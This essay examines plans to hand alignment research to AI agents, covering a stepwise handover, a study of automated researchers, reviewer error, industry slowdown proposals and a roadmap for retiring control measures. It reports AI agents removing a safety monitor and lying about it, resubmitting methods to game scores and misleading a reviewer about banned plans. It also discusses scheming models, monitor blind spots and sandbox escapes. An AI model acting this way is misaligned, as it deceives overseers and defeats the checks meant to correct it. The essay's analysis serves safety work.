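The leading AI companies expect to hand much of their AI safety work to AI. Until then, control would let people use untrusted models for alignment research without serious harm. If that research produced a trustworthy model that was good at alignment, that model could work on aligning its successors, and control would matter less.

OpenAI announced a plan like this in 2023. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that a team there wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", because people wouldn't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team later collapsed, but Jan Leike, who co-led it and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, is still optimistic. He thinks researchers can put off aligning a superintelligence and first solve the much easier problem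 of building a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well.

### Handing over in steps

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, divide the plan into three steps before criticising it:

1. People build agents that can do practical alignment work, such as running experiments and designing tests, and confirm that the agents aren't scheming.
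2. People and agents align the next generation of agents and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the chance is low enough, that generation joins the work and helps to assess the one after it.
3. People hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

The first step needs evidence about the agents' motives, which nobody can yet provide with confidence. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentions that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. Control is the stopgap, since a developer can use agents it doesn't trust if its safeguards would catch sabotaged research. But sabotaged research is among the hardest harms for monitors to recognise.

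The second step requires each generation to be only slightly more capable than the last, so that existing agents can do the research needed to align the new one. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring. Bowkis and colleagues add that it must cover whether people will be able to judge the next generation's research, because that generation will help assess its own successor.

The third step requires people to recognise that agents outperform them, even at tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad.

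All of this has to happen before the safeguards fail. If they fail during the second step, the developer will have agents it can neither control nor trust, and those agents will already be doing much of its safety research.

### What automated researchers have managed so far

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work is an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In it, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included giving in to a user's mistaken belief, stating things the model knows to be false, and gaming a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

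Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it and submit the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent could train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on one another's results, but they never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

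The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would score one half. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this score across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method couldn't score well by improving just one.

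For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that none of the agents knew about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, to simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and left the model's general abilities intact.

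But the researchers submitted only about four ideas per failure, without seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each. If every entry were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, the best of the 154 would still come from the agents 97% of the time, and the agents would win on all seven failures about 83% of the time. Chen and colleagues take the result as a reason to divide the labour, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents searching for methods and people refining the best ones. They don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

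The search is cheap. At $4 an hour each, five agents working for two days cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 that one person costs for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods the study reported came from a cheating attempt. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor that approved their code used the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

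One experiment resembled the second step of the handover plan in that a weaker model had to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating roughly 2,400 training examples meant to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on them scored 65% on an audit of those failures, which is impressive for so few examples. The released model, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve that version's score on the same audit.

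Chen and colleagues chose failures for which benchmarks already existed. An unknown failure has no benchmark, and a failure that appears only after days of work would take much longer to test. They therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Agents have also done much worse at open-ended research, as in the experiment where experts rejected both papers that agents wrote. According to Fortune (2026), people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed, and researchers rarely handed off high-level planning.

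### Good research and convincing research

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could lead people to confidently deploy a dangerously misaligned model even if no agent is scheming. Some alignment tasks, such as getting a program to run, are easy to check. Others have no clear standard, and people make systematic errors when judging them. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model trained to lie reveals about a large model that might lie for its own reasons.

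Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce research that people find convincing, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Suppose 20 of 100 papers are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of these, two get through, about 2% of the accepted papers. If the errors are harder to spot and reviewers catch only half, ten get through, about 11%.

Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model taking the test can see that it is being tested.

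An assessment can be wrong even if each paper is right as far as it goes. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers are worthless if it is. The chance of scheming is then

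$$0.9\times 0.001+0.1\times 0.5\approx 5\%,$$

about 50 times higher. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions like this, and a developer may not know which ones.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, after experiments contradicted it and a better theory replaced it. But an alignment researcher who wrongly declares a model safe may discover the mistake only when the model does serious harm.

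One reply is that human researchers make the same kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot. This reply is strongest if models will improve quickly anyway, because people working without AI might then produce sounder research, but too late to use it.

Leike replies that models have become more aligned with each generation. But he concedes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since the models aren't really superhuman. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whom Transformer also interviewed, thinks good behaviour in a chatbot is very weak evidence of how a far more capable model would behave when working alone.

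Two technical solutions might help, though neither is ready. The first is to train agents on tasks people can grade, such as predicting the results of alignment experiments, and hope that the skill carries over to judging whether a model will scheme. If people can't grade those judgements, they can't check whether the skill has carried over. The second is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the pieces will still be hard to judge, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to recombine pieces whose uncertainties are related.

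Developers could at least measure how well reviewers catch errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having a red team hide errors in a body of research and counting how many the reviewers find. This would be a control evaluation for research, with the usual weakness that the red team may not hide errors as well as a future model would. But if reviewers missed many of them, the developer would have a very good reason not to hand the research over to AI.

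### Slowing down

A slower pace of development would give this research more time. In *An Alien Mind* (September 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued both that automated researchers should concentrate on alignment and on building safety cases for more capable models, and that developers should slow down when they aren't confident in the results. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI reported on the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day worked by a person.

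Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to The Vanguard USA, he called for common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

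In November Pachocki proposed limits on how capable models become. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This would suit a developer whose safeguards are about to fail, because progress would stop until something could replace them. A limit on the rate of progress would instead suit the handover plan, because it would keep each generation close to the last.

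Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. Its logarithm is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability the model gives to the right token. The table uses the figures that Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports, and assumes that OpenAI takes natural logarithms, as is usual.

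| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, but nobody knows which |

Such small differences matter a great deal, so developers would have to measure them the same way. They currently use different test data, and OpenAI's comes from its own internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made the same objection, while Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

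According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. The most serious for control is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A model could therefore become much better at defeating its safeguards while staying within the limit, unless the agreement's other measurements detected the change.

The proposal also doesn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

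Safety cases can be used to set limits without a common numerical threshold. Buhl and colleagues include training in the development that a safety case can cover, so a regulator or a company's own policy could require a convincing case before training continues. OpenAI's September guidelines do something like this for reinforcement learning. In an early comparison of three developers' safety policies, METR found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate, though a company can remove such conditions from its own policy.

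### The case against slowing down

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Pachocki's limits would need the agreement of Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, and the November reports don't mention any other developer accepting them. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September doesn't replace such an agreement, because it is self-regulation that nobody can legally enforce, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Meanwhile, The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company that wants to build self-improving AI, raised $650 million from investors. Some employees of the leading companies expect commercial pressure to outweigh caution, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

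States face the same problem. The newsletter Import AI (2026) lists policy ideas for automated AI research, including keeping international cooperation possible and extending the US lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. These two could easily conflict, because a rival that sees the United States pulling further ahead has less reason to accept limits. A lead also gives a country more time only if it is willing to give up some of that lead. The list also includes better technology for verifying what others are training, which would help more because neither side would have to trust the other's claims.

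Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing AI development quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents built by others. This is a good reason to put today's best models to work on security, which he also recommends, but a weaker reason to train the next generation before anyone can monitor it, unless a less careful developer is about to do so.

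A slowdown might also hold up alignment research. Monitoring the chain of thought became possible only because developers had built reasoning models, and Pachocki says that most concrete progress on alignment has been tied to general progress in this way. But he also doubts that AI will speed up work on alignment and monitoring as much as it speeds up work on capabilities, where it could bring an "avalanche" of advances as soon as 2027. If he is right about both, a complete halt would delay some alignment research, but continuing at full speed would leave alignment further behind capabilities.

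In the interview with Reed, Geoffrey Irving is less worried about the costs. Companies have barely learned to use the models they already have, so he would expect years of economic growth even if all new training stopped, though he admits that stronger models would bring further benefits. He thinks fewer than ten company leaders and politicians could slow development substantially. He also points out that a pause of a few months would let developers use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower. No company could use such methods while racing a competitor, so coordination would raise the limit on how much safety measures can slow developers down, as well as giving them more time.

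### What would a credible roadmap specify?

A developer that plans to replace its control measures should be able to say when it will stop relying on each one. It can keep running a monitor that has become unreliable, because the monitor may still catch something, but it can no longer rely on that monitor in its safety case.

The developer has to start building the replacement well before that point. Suppose a safeguard fails when models reach a time horizon of 167 hours, the replacement takes nine months to build, and horizons double every four months. Horizons grow almost fivefold in nine months, so work has to begin by the time models reach a horizon of about 35 hours.

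The triggers should be results that the developer can observe. The table gives some illustrative ones.

| Measure | Evidence for no longer relying on it | Possible replacement | If no replacement is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red team | It can't find attacks that the newest model finds, even with help | The model itself, trained on examples of attacks | Don't widen the model's access |
| Monitoring written reasoning | It misses more than 1 in 100 planted attacks | Monitors of actions or internal activity that pass the same test | Go back to the last model that passed |
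| Trusted editing | Edited work is worth no more than the trusted model's own | Strong models only for the parts that people can test | Use the trusted model |
| Sandbox with outside connections | A red team gets out through flaws nobody knew about | A simpler boundary with fewer connections | Suspend the work |

Someone also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under OpenAI's guidelines, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run, which is better than requiring all of them to agree to stop. But they all work for a company that loses money when training stops. Pachocki's suggestion of auditors or public bodies would be more credible if these outsiders could see the evidence and halt the work.

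The last column matters most, because a company may well reach the trigger with nothing to replace the measure. OpenAI was in roughly this position when it let Astra's better alignment test results make up for reasoning that was harder to monitor. It made that decision when the model was finished and waiting for release, so it had a strong incentive to find the results good enough. A roadmap would set out in advance which alignment results could make up for weaker monitoring, and would require the company to hold back a model that didn't achieve them.
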